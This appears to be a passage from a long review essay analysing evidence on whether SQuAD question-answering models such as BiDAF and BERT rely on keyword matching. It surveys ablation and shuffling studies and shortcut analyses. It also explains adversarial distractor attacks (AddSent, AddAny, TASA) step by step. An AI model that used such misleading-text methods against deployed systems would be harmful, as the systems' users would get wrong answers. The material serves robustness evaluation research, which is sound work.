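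Min and colleagues checked 50 SQuAD questions by hand and found that 92% of the answerable ones needed only one sentence of the passage. A model that concentrated on one sentence would usually be doing the right thing, so this row of the table is weak evidence of whether a model understands what it reads.

As with Gospić and Prague, finding the right sentence does not always settle the answer. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, Denver's defense "sacked" a football player, Newton, seven times and forced him into three turnovers. The question is how many times the defense forced Newton into turnovers. Both numbers are the right type, so a reader has to work out which one goes with "turnovers". In 34% of the 50 errors Min and colleagues sampled, the model similarly had the right sentence but failed on a complicated meaning.

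### Shuffled words

In the row for shuffled words, BiDAF scored more than ten F1 points higher than on normal text, even though the answer sentence was now a few words in random order. This looks like the strongest evidence against comprehension, but Cao and colleagues describe the row as the best results among the shuffled texts and don't say how many orders they tried.

Taking the best of several attempts raises a score even if shuffling doesn't help the model. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in any given order, independently of the other orders, it would answer 97% of the questions correctly in at least one of five orders.

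Cao and colleagues took the procedure from *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues tried 100 random word orders for each pair of sentences. RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, labeled 90.6% of the pairs correctly when the words were in their normal order. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right label in at least one of the random orders. Sinha and colleagues note that this second figure should approach 100% as the number of orders grows.

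They also report averages, which are much lower. RoBERTa gave the right label in 70.7% of the shuffled orders for pairs it had labelled correctly in normal order. Combined with their figure for the other pairs, this implies an accuracy of about 67% for a single random order. That is still far above the one third expected from guessing, so RoBERTa could label many pairs correctly without normal word order, but shuffling lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. The corresponding average for Cao and colleagues' fragments would show whether shuffling lowers the accuracy of BERT and BiDAF at all.

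Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts 200 shuffled pairs, all chosen because RoBERTa had labelled them correctly. The experts labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly, but choosing the pairs this way favours the model in the comparison.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Cao and colleagues' conclusion depends on what it means for a model to rely on a word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish between cues that are necessary for the right answer and cues that are sufficient for it. They define both by asking how the right label of an example would change if someone changed the cue. Let X be the feature in question, x the cue, Y the right label and y a particular label:

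probability of necessity = P(Y would not be y if X were not x, given that X = x and Y = y)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y would be y if X were x, given that X is not x and Y is not y)

A cue has a high probability of necessity if removing it usually changes the correct label, and a high probability of sufficiency if adding it usually produces that label.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the same sentence-pair task. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not, so the overlap between the sentences has a high probability of necessity. Overlap is not sufficient, though, because "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same content words and doesn't follow either.

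Good readers also depend on shared words. Someone who understands the Moscone Center sentence uses the building's name to see that the sentence is relevant, and would be less certain without it. But the name alone does not make San Francisco the right answer, since a sentence could mention the building and several cities. Keyword matching is a problem because it ignores the other things the answer depends on. As Joshi and colleagues point out, removing a cue only tests whether it is necessary, and even an ideal model should change its answer when a necessary cue is removed.

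The conditions that keep only one kind of word test something else, which is whether those words are sufficient for the model's own prediction. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the usual measures:

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence when only the chosen words remain

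comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence when the chosen words are gone

Confidence here means the probability the model gives to its original prediction. A low sufficiency value means confidence stays high when only the chosen words are kept, and a high comprehensiveness value means it falls when they are removed. Cao and colleagues' conditions are rough versions of these measures, with EM and F1 in place of confidence.

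BERT scored 86.4 F1 with only the shared lexical words and the answer left in the sentence, so those words were usually enough. But it also uses other words. Removing either the shared entities or the shared function words from the full sentence lowered its score by three to four points, and it still scored 71.5 F1 without the shared lexical words. The claim that the models rely mainly on keywords fits BiDAF better, since it lost about a third of its F1 without the shared lexical words, while BERT lost a fifth.

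### Behaviour on text unlike the training data

A model may also treat a fragment differently from a normal sentence because its training data contained nothing like it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained, and the models were as confident as before, although people were less accurate on the shortened inputs. The paper attributes this partly to the models' overconfidence. If models are confident on almost any input, a correct answer on a fragment is weak evidence of how they process a full sentence.

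Hase and colleagues explain that when text is unlike a model's training data, the model's behaviour depends less on what it has learned and more on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. On such text, an ablation score partly measures these accidents, although it is meant to measure how the model has learned to use the deleted words.

This problem is probably worse when words are deleted than when only the answer sentence is kept, since that is at least a normal sentence. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) uses a language model's vectors to measure how far altered texts are from ordinary ones. The distance was 8.6 for texts with missing words and 4.1 for texts with missing sentences.

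As a remedy, Hase and colleagues also trained models on incomplete texts. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six text classification datasets, accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models handled incomplete texts much better. But this training produces a different model, and a BERT trained on fragments of SQuAD might learn to depend on shared words more, or less, than the BERT that Cao and colleagues tested.

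Experimenters can also replace words with others that fit the context, so that the sentence still looks normal. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) uses a language model to choose the replacements in a study of hate speech detection. When the experimenters used blanks instead, the numbers changed but the overall trends were the same. If that holds for SQuAD, the odd look of the fragments would affect the size of Cao and colleagues' results more than their direction.

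### Better controls

Three changes to the answer sentence would help to separate keyword matching from the use of relations between words:

| Change to the answer sentence | Expected if the model matches keywords | Expected if it uses relations between words |
|---|---|---|
| Replace shared words with synonyms | Score falls | Score stays about the same |
| Delete as many unshared content words | Score stays about the same | Score falls when those words matter |
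| Keep the shared words but change how they relate, so that another answer is right | Model often gives the wrong answer | Model gives the new answer |

Replacing a shared word with a synonym removes the match but keeps the meaning, whereas deleting the word removes both. Cao and colleagues replace shared words with synonyms in their attack, but they search for the replacements that hurt the model most, so their result doesn't show the average effect of synonym replacement. Synonyms are also an imperfect test, because BERT may represent "located" and "situated" by similar vectors and match them anyway.

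The most direct test is to change the relation but keep the shared words. For example, someone could rewrite the sentence as "The Moscone Center, which a San Francisco firm designed, is located in Oakland." It still contains the building's name and the word "located", but the right answer is now Oakland. A program that picked the place name closest to "Moscone Center" would answer San Francisco.

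But the rewritten sentence also has a more complicated structure, which might be why a model gets it wrong. Joshi and colleagues found that structure can have a large effect. They tested models on sentence pairs in which one sentence shares most or all of its words with the other but does not follow from it. On pairs from the ordinary development data, BERT was right 82.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.6%. On HANS, a set of pairs built for this purpose, the figures were 12.9% and 56.2%. The HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers". The low scores could come from reliance on overlap, from trouble with the constructions, or from both. For SQuAD, one could check this by also testing the model on sentences with the same structure in which the nearest place name is the right answer.

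## How much of the text can be damaged before the models fail?

Cao and colleagues altered only one sentence of the passage. Other researchers have damaged whole passages, questions and even training data to find out what else the models don't need. Many of their results support the claim that SQuAD requires little reading, but fewer support the narrower claim that models match keywords. A model that needs little of the text might instead match answer types, favour one part of the passage or use cues in the question alone.

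### Pairing skills with deletions

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* reports the widest set of these experiments. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues listed 12 skills that a reader might need and paired each with a deletion or other change to the text that should make the skill unusable. For example, they shuffled the words to test whether questions require word order. If a model answers a question correctly both before and after the change, the question does not require that skill.

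If a model succeeds on the damaged text, that shows the question does not require the skill being tested. Failure does not prove that the question requires it, because a different model might still succeed. The method is therefore better at identifying undemanding questions than at explaining how a model answers them.

The team applied it to ten datasets, five of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on normal text and tested it on damaged text, except that for the part-of-speech tags they also trained it on the altered text. The table gives the SQuAD 1.1 scores and shows whether a program could still use the two main shortcuts after each change.

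| Change | BERT's F1 | Keyword matching still possible? | Answer-type matching still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Only content words kept in the passage | 80.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question kept | 68.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Words replaced by part-of-speech tags | 61.2 | Yes | Barely |
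| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | Barely | Yes |
| Only the question word kept in the question | 15.2 | No | Yes |
| No question | 12.0 | No | No |

BERT hardly needs sentence order, and it can do without most function words. Deleting pronouns, logical words such as "not" and "if", or causal words such as "because" also lowered its score by less than a point. But each of these deletions removed only about two words from a passage of nearly 150, so they would often have left the part needed to answer the question intact.

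Keeping only the most similar sentence lowers scores partly because it removes some of the answers. An earlier count by Sugawara and colleagues found that this sentence contains the answer to only about 76% of SQuAD's questions, so no model could score much higher than that. BERT's 68.5 is fairly close to the limit.

The shuffling left some short phrases intact. To keep the answer in one piece, the team cut the text into chunks as long as the answer and shuffled the chunks. If the answer were "San Francisco", the sentence about the Moscone Center would be cut into pairs of words, and "Moscone Center" and "located in" would both survive.

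BERT scored 26 points higher when the chunks were shuffled within their sentences than when they were shuffled across the whole passage. Keyword matching would produce this gap, because it needs the words shared with the question to be near the answer, but so would any method that depends on knowing which words belong together. A program that only counted shared words in each sentence would lose no points from shuffling within sentences, whereas BERT lost 29.

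Part of that loss may come from BERT's unfamiliarity with shuffled text. BERT scored 82.4 when it was also trained on shuffled sentences. Shuffled sentences therefore contain enough information to answer most SQuAD questions, but this doesn't show that a normally trained BERT ignores word order.

Recent language models also tolerate shuffling in at least one other setting. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given written-out reasoning with its words shuffled answered 62% to 90% of competition mathematics problems correctly. When random words replaced the originals, they answered less than 3% correctly.

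### Matching words without their meanings

The part-of-speech tags give the most specific evidence for keyword matching. The team replaced every word with its part of speech and a number, using the same number wherever a word recurred. In one SQuAD example, the question is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" and the passage says that "the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". "Virgin Mary" became "noun7 noun8" in both, and the answer, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", became "noun27 noun28 noun29".

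Each word's number changed from one passage to the next, so BERT could not learn what any number stood for. Question words were numbered too, so it could hardly tell "who" from "when". BERT could use only which words matched, their parts of speech and their order, and with these it reached 61.2 F1, two thirds of its normal score.

The result shows that a large share of SQuAD's questions can be answered without knowing what any content word means, as long as one can see where the question's words recur in the passage. It does not show that matching alone is enough, because word order still carries information about how words relate. The result also comes from a model trained on tags.

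The same change reduced BERT's accuracy from 68.8% to 26.1% on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams, where guessing gives 25%. The right option often shares too few words with the passage for matching to work. On HotpotQA, whose questions come with several paragraphs, F1 fell from 63.6 to 16.8. With the irrelevant paragraphs removed, it fell only from 76.3 to 56.4, so matching is much more useful when there is less irrelevant text.

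The team also checked whether people could still solve the altered questions. They took 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered perfectly on intact text and counted a question as solvable if a person could find a reasonable basis for the answer in the remaining text.

| Change | Solvable for people | BERT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Only content words kept | 100% | 86.7 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 70% | 77.6 |
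| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5 |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3 |

With 20 questions, none of these gaps is larger than three questions, so BERT did little on these texts that people could not. This weakens the argument that a good score on damaged text proves a lack of comprehension, since a person who understands the original can often answer questions from the damaged version too. The gap was larger on RACE. With words shuffled across the passage, people could solve 30% of the sampled questions and BERT answered 75%, probably with help from cues in the answer options.

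If models generally rely on keyword matching, they should also do so on new datasets. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA and three other datasets, and tested each of the five models on all five. More models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with the passage, but the opposite was true for unanswerable questions. Kwon and colleagues found the same reversal on SQuAD 2.0, and Sen and Saffari's results include models tested on datasets they were not fine-tuned on.

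The transfer scores are less informative. On every dataset, models trained on other datasets scored lower than the model trained on that one. The model trained on SQuAD scored 75.6 F1 on SQuAD, 48.7 on Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, and 20.2 on QuAC, whose questions come from conversations about Wikipedia articles. The best score on SQuAD without SQuAD training was 53.5, while the best on QuAC without QuAC training was 21.6. Sen and Saffari took this as a sign that SQuAD is easier than QuAC. But half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions have no answer, so a model that always declined to answer would score about 50.

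Sen and Saffari also corrupted the training data, replacing correct answers with random text from the same passage. With half the answers wrong, F1 on SQuAD's answerable questions fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% wrong it was still 32.1. On TriviaQA, which pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia articles, F1 fell from 46.8 to 10.9 with half the answers wrong and to zero with 90% wrong.

They concluded that some SQuAD questions are trivial to answer. That may be right, but a tenth of SQuAD's roughly 87,000 answerable training questions is still almost 9,000 correct examples, and only these follow a consistent pattern. The pattern must be easier to learn in SQuAD than in TriviaQA. This experiment doesn't show whether it consists of matching keywords or something more demanding.

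### Answer types and shortened questions

Cutting a question short removes most of its keywords but leaves the word that indicates the type of answer. When Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first four words of each SQuAD question, its F1 fell from 77.2 to 44.6. It fell to 25.0 with two words and 14.9 with one. BERT, a larger model, scored 15.2 with only the question word, just three points more than with no question at all. The word "who" doesn't help a model much when a paragraph names several people. The first four words often include a keyword as well, as in "What city did Tesla".

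When Sen and Saffari kept only the first word of each TriviaQA question, their BERT model's F1 score fell from 58.7 to 31.8, a loss of 46%. BiDAF had lost 75% in the earlier study, falling from 49.3 to 12.5. From this comparison, they suggested that BERT might have overfitted more, that is, adapted more closely to the quirks of its training data.

The two tests were too different to support this. BiDAF was tested on 430 questions and had to mark an answer to every one. BERT was tested on 14,229 questions, some of which had no answer, and it could decline to answer. It scored 58.7 on all the questions but 46.8 on the answerable ones, which implies that at least 22% were unanswerable. Much of the 31.8 it scored when given only the first word could therefore come from declining. BERT scored 30.4 with no question, so the first word added 1.4 points. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer,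 BERT and BiDAF fell to almost the same level.

Declining to answer also explains why Sen and Saffari's BERT scored 22.8 on SQuAD 2.0 when given only the first word of the question, but 49.5 when given none of it. They attributed the increase mainly to better results on unanswerable questions.

To test how well answer types work without a trained model, Sen and Saffari built two baselines that pick named entities from the passage. One returned the first person named for "who", the first date for "when", the first location for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". It scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD and 35.9 on Natural Questions. The other ignored the question and always returned the first person named, yet it scored 26.7 and 24.1.

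Answer-type matching probably doesn't explain the second baseline's SQuAD score. Names of people, places and all other entities together make up only about a third of the answers in SQuAD 1.1, so the first person named can't be the right answer to as many as a quarter of the questions. The baseline presumably got credit for unanswerable questions whose passages mention no people. Using the question word added just 3.3 points. So answer-type matching achieves little by itself on SQuAD, though it can be useful once keywords have narrowed down the text, as in Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic.

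*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words on average without changing the model's answers, while people's F1 fell from about 81 to 32. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model became more confident in its correct answer. This doesn't show that models can answer from any small part of a question, because the procedure deleted only words whose removal left the answer unchanged. When questions were shortened by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the first word, BiDAF usually failed.

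One of these examples counts against simple keyword matching. The question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gives one place for the Panthers and another for the Broncos. "Broncos" is the keyword that distinguishes the two sentences, yet it was the first word removed from the question, and the model still chose the right place. Ignoring the team's name is a failure to read the question, but a program searching for shared names would have used it.

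### Cues in the question alone

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether models needed both the passage and the question. In one version of each dataset, they assigned questions at random. In the other, they filled the passages with gibberish that contained the candidate answers. The table shows F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for three fill-in-the-blank datasets.

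| Dataset | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news stories | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test (names) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |

A model scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI puzzle types without a usable question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" by comparison. SQuAD's format explains some of the difference, because its passages contain hundreds of possible spans, while Who-did-What offers only three or four candidates, so a guess will often be right.

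A good result here does not rule out keyword matching either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) cite this verdict on SQuAD as an example of an inference that can mislead. They added a code word to each sentence in a sentence-pair task, so that only the two words together revealed the right label. A model that saw one sentence could learn nothing from the code, but a model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding anything. Keyword matching is the same kind of pattern, because a model can find the shared words only by comparing the question with the passage.

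Cues in the question alone do matter for some datasets. In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) found that RoBERTa could guess 47.1% of RACE answers from just the question and the options. Sen and Saffari found a cue in SQuAD 2.0 as well, where 85% of the training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable. When they negated the test questions, the SQuAD model gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on the other four datasets, where the cue was much weaker, often kept the original answer. The SQuAD model's low rate may therefore reflect this cue rather than an understanding of negation.

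A model that sees the full input may not use a cue even when one exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats this point for current evaluations. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pairing questions with passages from unrelated examples. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 changed their answers about 98% to 99% of the time, so they were not answering from the question alone. Elazar and colleagues note that a model relying on lexical overlap would also do well on this test, since an unrelated passage is unlikely to share many words with the question.

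Recent language models may also be able to answer from the question alone because they already know the answer. *EpiQAL* (2026) compares models' scores on an epidemiology test with and without the source article. On one part of the test, the right article raised exact match by about 20 and 24 points for two models but made little difference for two others.

### Answer position and mixtures of shortcuts

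About a third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT only on questions with answers in that sentence. It then scored 85.8 F1 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else, so BERT can learn to rely on position almost completely. After training on all of SQuAD, however, it scored 88.7 on the first group and 88.6 on the second. It also loses little accuracy when the sentences are reordered, which again suggests that position matters little to a normally trained BERT.

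Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared position with the other two shortcuts. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts could solve: the answer was in the first sentence, that sentence shared the longest run of words with the question, and the answer was the only entity of its type in the passage. Then they tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts could solve.

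Both models did best on questions where only position worked, so they had learned that shortcut most readily. But they also did better where only word matching or only type matching worked than where all three shortcuts failed. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a mixture of the shortcuts. The proportions could well differ after training on all of SQuAD, where looking in the first sentence fails for two questions out of three.

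## Do matching words in the wrong sentence mislead the models?

Passages with deleted or scrambled sentences are unlike anything in a model's training data, which makes it hard to interpret how models perform on them. Some researchers have instead left the passage intact and added a distractor sentence, which resembles the question but does not answer it. People who follow the text should be able to ignore the distractor, but a program that matches keywords may choose it because it matches the question more closely than the answer sentence does.

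Jia and Liang ran the first well-known test of this kind in 2017. One of their passages says that Peyton Manning became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl at 39, breaking the record John Elway set when he won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" BiDAF Ensemble, which combines several BiDAF models, correctly answered John Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model's answer changed to Jeff Dean.

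The new sentence is about a jersey number, not an age, and about a different game. It shares little with the question except "quarterback", "Bowl" and some similar numbers. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that a model can't tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They contrast it with the better-known oversensitivity of image classifiers, whose answers can change when an image is altered too slightly for people to see.

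### How AddSent makes a distractor sentence

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list with 26 types. In this case it picks "Central Park".
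3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and counts only the model's worst answer. If no sentence is approved, the passage stays the same, so the scores include some questions with unaltered passages. A variant called AddOneSent adds one randomly chosen approved sentence without testing it on the model first.

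Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to 46.6 with AddOneSent. The two versions of a network called Mnemonic Reader scored highest on AddSent, at about 46. Jia and Liang suggest this is because the network compares distant parts of the passage with each other, which may help it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

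The sixteen models included Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression, whose score fell from 50.4 to 23.2, a loss of 54%. The average loss across all the models was 52%. The neural networks scored much higher than the logistic regression on ordinary questions, but they lost about the same proportion of their score when a distractor was present.

### Is word matching the cause?

Jia and Liang examined the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and a similar network, Match-LSTM. They took the questions that a model answered exactly right without the distractor sentence but wrong once it was added. In 96.6% of these failures, the model chose a span in the distractor sentence.

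This shows where the wrong answers came from but not why the models chose them. Neither the distractor's fixed position as the last sentence nor the short list of fake answers seems to matter much. An ordinary BiDAF model scored 34.8 on the usual version and 34.3 on a variant that put the distractor first and used different fake answers.

Two comparisons between successes and failures point more directly to matching:

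- Among the questions that BiDAF Ensemble still got right, 41.5% had a run of four words in common with the original passage. Among its failures, only 21.0% did.
- Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes but only 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word, and in a short question this can be enough to make the distractor irrelevant. A long question keeps most of its words.

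So the model failed less often when the original text matched the question closely, and also when the distractor probably matched it poorly. A program that chose the better-matching sentence would show both patterns. The model had answered all these questions correctly before the distractor was added, so even if questions that copy a phrase from the passage are also easier in other ways, that can't explain much.

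AddSent does not separate keyword matching from answer-type matching, because the fake answer normally has the right type. In at least one case, though, answer-type matching can't explain the error. The question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The model answered "corruption", although the question asks for a method.

A model could also fail because it confuses similar names, even if it does pay attention to how the words in a sentence relate. AddSent swaps a name for the nearest one in GloVe, the same table of word vectors that BiDAF uses as input, so BiDAF may represent "NBC" and "ABC" almost identically. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, make the general point that replacing a name with one that has a very similar vector barely changes how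 the model represents the sentence. In 100 failures that Jia and Liang examined, the distractor had a changed name in 75, a word replaced by its opposite in 33 and a changed number or date in 17 (some had more than one change).

### Gibberish distractors

Another method, AddAny, doesn't require the distractor to be a real sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected F1. The result is usually gibberish full of question words. Average F1 for the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

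In a version called AddCommon, the search could use only common words, and the average was 46.1. Letting it use the question's words as well lowered the average by a further 39 points, which fits keyword matching. But the models lost almost 30 points to strings that did not draw on the question, so the search must also have found other weaknesses.

Some misleading strings affected one model far more than another. Those that reduced a single BiDAF model to 4.8 F1 left the single Match-LSTM model at 58.4. The AddSent sentences transferred between models much better. BiDAF scored 34.3 F1 on the sentences chosen to mislead it, 40.3 on those chosen to mislead Match-LSTM, and 45.7 on randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the two models share the weakness AddSent exposes.

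Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives a reason not to read too much into very low scores on tests of this kind. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Bowman was writing about datasets in which people look for questions that a model gets wrong, but the same applies to an automated search. The score of 6.7 shows that misleading strings exist for most questions, but not how often a model would meet one by accident.

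### Are people misled too?

Jia and Liang also gave the questions to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people for each one. The crowdworkers' F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent (a drop of 13.1 points) and 89.2 on AddOneSent (a drop of 3.4).

AddOneSent gives a fairer figure than AddSent, which counts the worst of up to five answers and so magnifies the effect of people's occasional careless mistakes. If a group has a 5% chance of making such a mistake each time it reads a passage, it has a 23% chance of making at least one over five readings, even if the passage is the same every time. Jia and Liang's records support this explanation, since only 27.3% of the people's new errors came from the added sentence.

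On AddOneSent, the models lost about 29 points on average, while people lost 3.4. Jia and Liang also checked 100 distractors that had misled BiDAF Ensemble and found only one that could be read as answering the question, because the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic".

### Twin answer sentences

Cao and colleagues followed their word ablation with an attack that weakens the match in the right sentence and plants a good match in a wrong one. They call it the Twin Answer Sentences Attack, or TASA, because it turns the answer sentence into two:

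- The first keeps the answer but replaces shared lexical words with synonyms. It takes the place of the original sentence.
- The second is a copy of the original that keeps the shared lexical words but changes other names and nouns, as well as the answer. It goes at the end of the passage.

In one example, the question is "By what process can active immunity be generated in an artificial manner?" The answer sentence, "Active immunity can also be generated artificially, through vaccination", became "Alive immunity can also be produced artificially, through vaccination". The planted copy was "Active irradiation can also be generated artificially, through sword - cut." BERT answered "sword - cut". (By its own rules, the program should have left "immunity" in the copy, since the question contains it too.)

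The program tries many replacements and keeps those that most reduce the probability the model assigns to the right answer. When rewording the answer sentence, it also discards versions that read badly or for which another model classifies the question as unanswerable. Cao and colleagues tested the attack on BiDAF, the smaller version of BERT, and the larger version of SpanBERT, a BERT variant trained to predict whole spans of missing text.

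| | BiDAF | BERT | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unaltered passages | 75.97 | 88.23 | 94.00 |
| F1 after TASA | 49.44 | 50.87 | 65.50 |
| Overlap with the planted answer, unaltered passages | 12.68 | 15.08 | 16.06 |
| Overlap with the planted answer, after TASA | 26.34 | 39.19 | 33.20 |

The last two rows are F1 scores that compare the model's answers with the planted answer instead of the right one, not the percentage of questions on which the model chose the planted answer. Even on unaltered passages, which do not contain the planted answer, these scores are above zero because some planted answers share words with the right one. BERT's score against the planted answer rose by 24 points on the altered passages, while its normal F1 fell by 37. Many of its errors therefore came from the planted sentence, but not all. For instance, Levi's Stadium opened in 2014, and the planted sentence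 said that a "door" opened on June 2, 2013. Asked when the stadium opened, BERT answered May 21, 2013, the day football team owners voted to hold the Super Bowl there.

Another version of the attack supports the same interpretation. BERT scored 68.9 when the planted copy kept the right answer and 50.9 when it gave a different one. A model that takes its answer from the copy would be correct in the first case, so about half of BERT's 37-point loss in the second case depends on the copy giving a different answer.

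### How the two edits combine

BERT scored 67.7 F1 with only the synonym edit and 70.9 with only the planted copy. The scores come from different sets of questions because the program could not make both edits for every question. Some answer sentences had no shared lexical word to replace, and others had no suitable name or noun to change.

Cao and colleagues report that the program made both edits in 50.2% of BERT's altered samples, and that BERT scored only 33.0 F1 on these. Their other figures imply that either edit alone would have left BERT at roughly 70 on the same questions. If BERT normally scores about 88 on them, each edit alone lowers its score by less than 20 points, but the two together lower it by 55.

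Keyword matching would explain why combining the two edits does so much damage. If only the copy is added, the answer sentence still matches the question at least as well as the copy does. If only the answer sentence is reworded, it may still be the best match in the passage. With both edits, the copy clearly matches better. However, a program that can make both kinds of edit also has more combinations to search, so it would probably do some extra damage whatever the model's weakness was.

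Cao and colleagues compared TASA with TextFooler, an existing attack that replaces words throughout the passage, whether or not they also occur in the question. BERT scored 78.2 F1 under TextFooler, about ten points higher than under TASA's synonym edit alone. This suggests that words shared with the question matter more than other words, though the two attacks altered different sets of questions and used different filters.

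### How much of the damage is the model's fault?

Dictionary synonyms are often wrong in context, as "alive" is for "active". In another passage, synonym substitution changed the statement that Nikola Tesla's father "had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood" to say that he "had in the beginning required him to". The question is what Tesla's father originally wanted him to do, and requiring is not quite the same as wanting.

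Cao and colleagues had people check 150 altered samples. The checkers judged that the expected answer was still correct in 79.1% of them, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Part of BERT's drop in score is therefore due to altered passages that no longer supported the expected answer.

Missing answers can't explain the whole loss. Even if the answer was gone in all of the other 21% and BERT got no credit for them, its usual score on the rest would have given it an F1 of about 70, not 51. That leaves at least 19 of the 37 lost points unexplained.

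The 21% may also be too high. Another attack, T3, adds a meaningless sentence and leaves the original passage unchanged, yet only 85.9% of the judgements for it were positive. Since the evidence for the answer was still there, many of the negative judgements probably reflect annotators' mistakes, confusion caused by the added text, or faults in SQuAD. Cao and colleagues did not report the figure for unaltered passages, which would show how far to adjust the 21%.

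### BiDAF, BERT and SpanBERT on the same distractors

Cao and colleagues also tested their three models on Jia and Liang's AddSent sentences. BiDAF scored 49.2 F1, compared with the 34.3 that Jia and Liang had reported. The two papers score the test differently. Jia and Liang count the worst answer for each of 1,000 questions, whereas Cao and colleagues report a score over 3,560 samples, with several samples per question, which implies that they averaged the results.

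*QAInfomax* (2019) reports a score of 51.0 for the smaller BERT under Jia and Liang's rule. This puts BERT ahead of BiDAF by about 17 points when only the worst answer counts and by about 15 on average, but BERT is also ahead on ordinary questions. Compared with their scores on the full development set, BiDAF lost 27 points in Cao and colleagues' test, BERT lost 24 and SpanBERT lost 14. BERT's advantage on distractors therefore comes mostly from its higher starting point. SpanBERT was less affected, but it is larger than this BERT and was pretrained differently, so we can't tell which difference helped.

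Reported scores for BERT vary more than the scoring rule can explain. *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) reports much lower scores than those Bowman quotes from another team.

| Model | Reported by | Unaltered | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | Jia and Liang | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| BiDAF | Cao and colleagues | 76.0 | 49.2 | |
| BERT | *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
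| BERT | *QAInfomax* | | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT | Bowman | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| BERT | Cao and colleagues | 88.2 | 64.6 | |
| XLNet | Bowman | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| SpanBERT | Cao and colleagues | 94.0 | 79.8 | |

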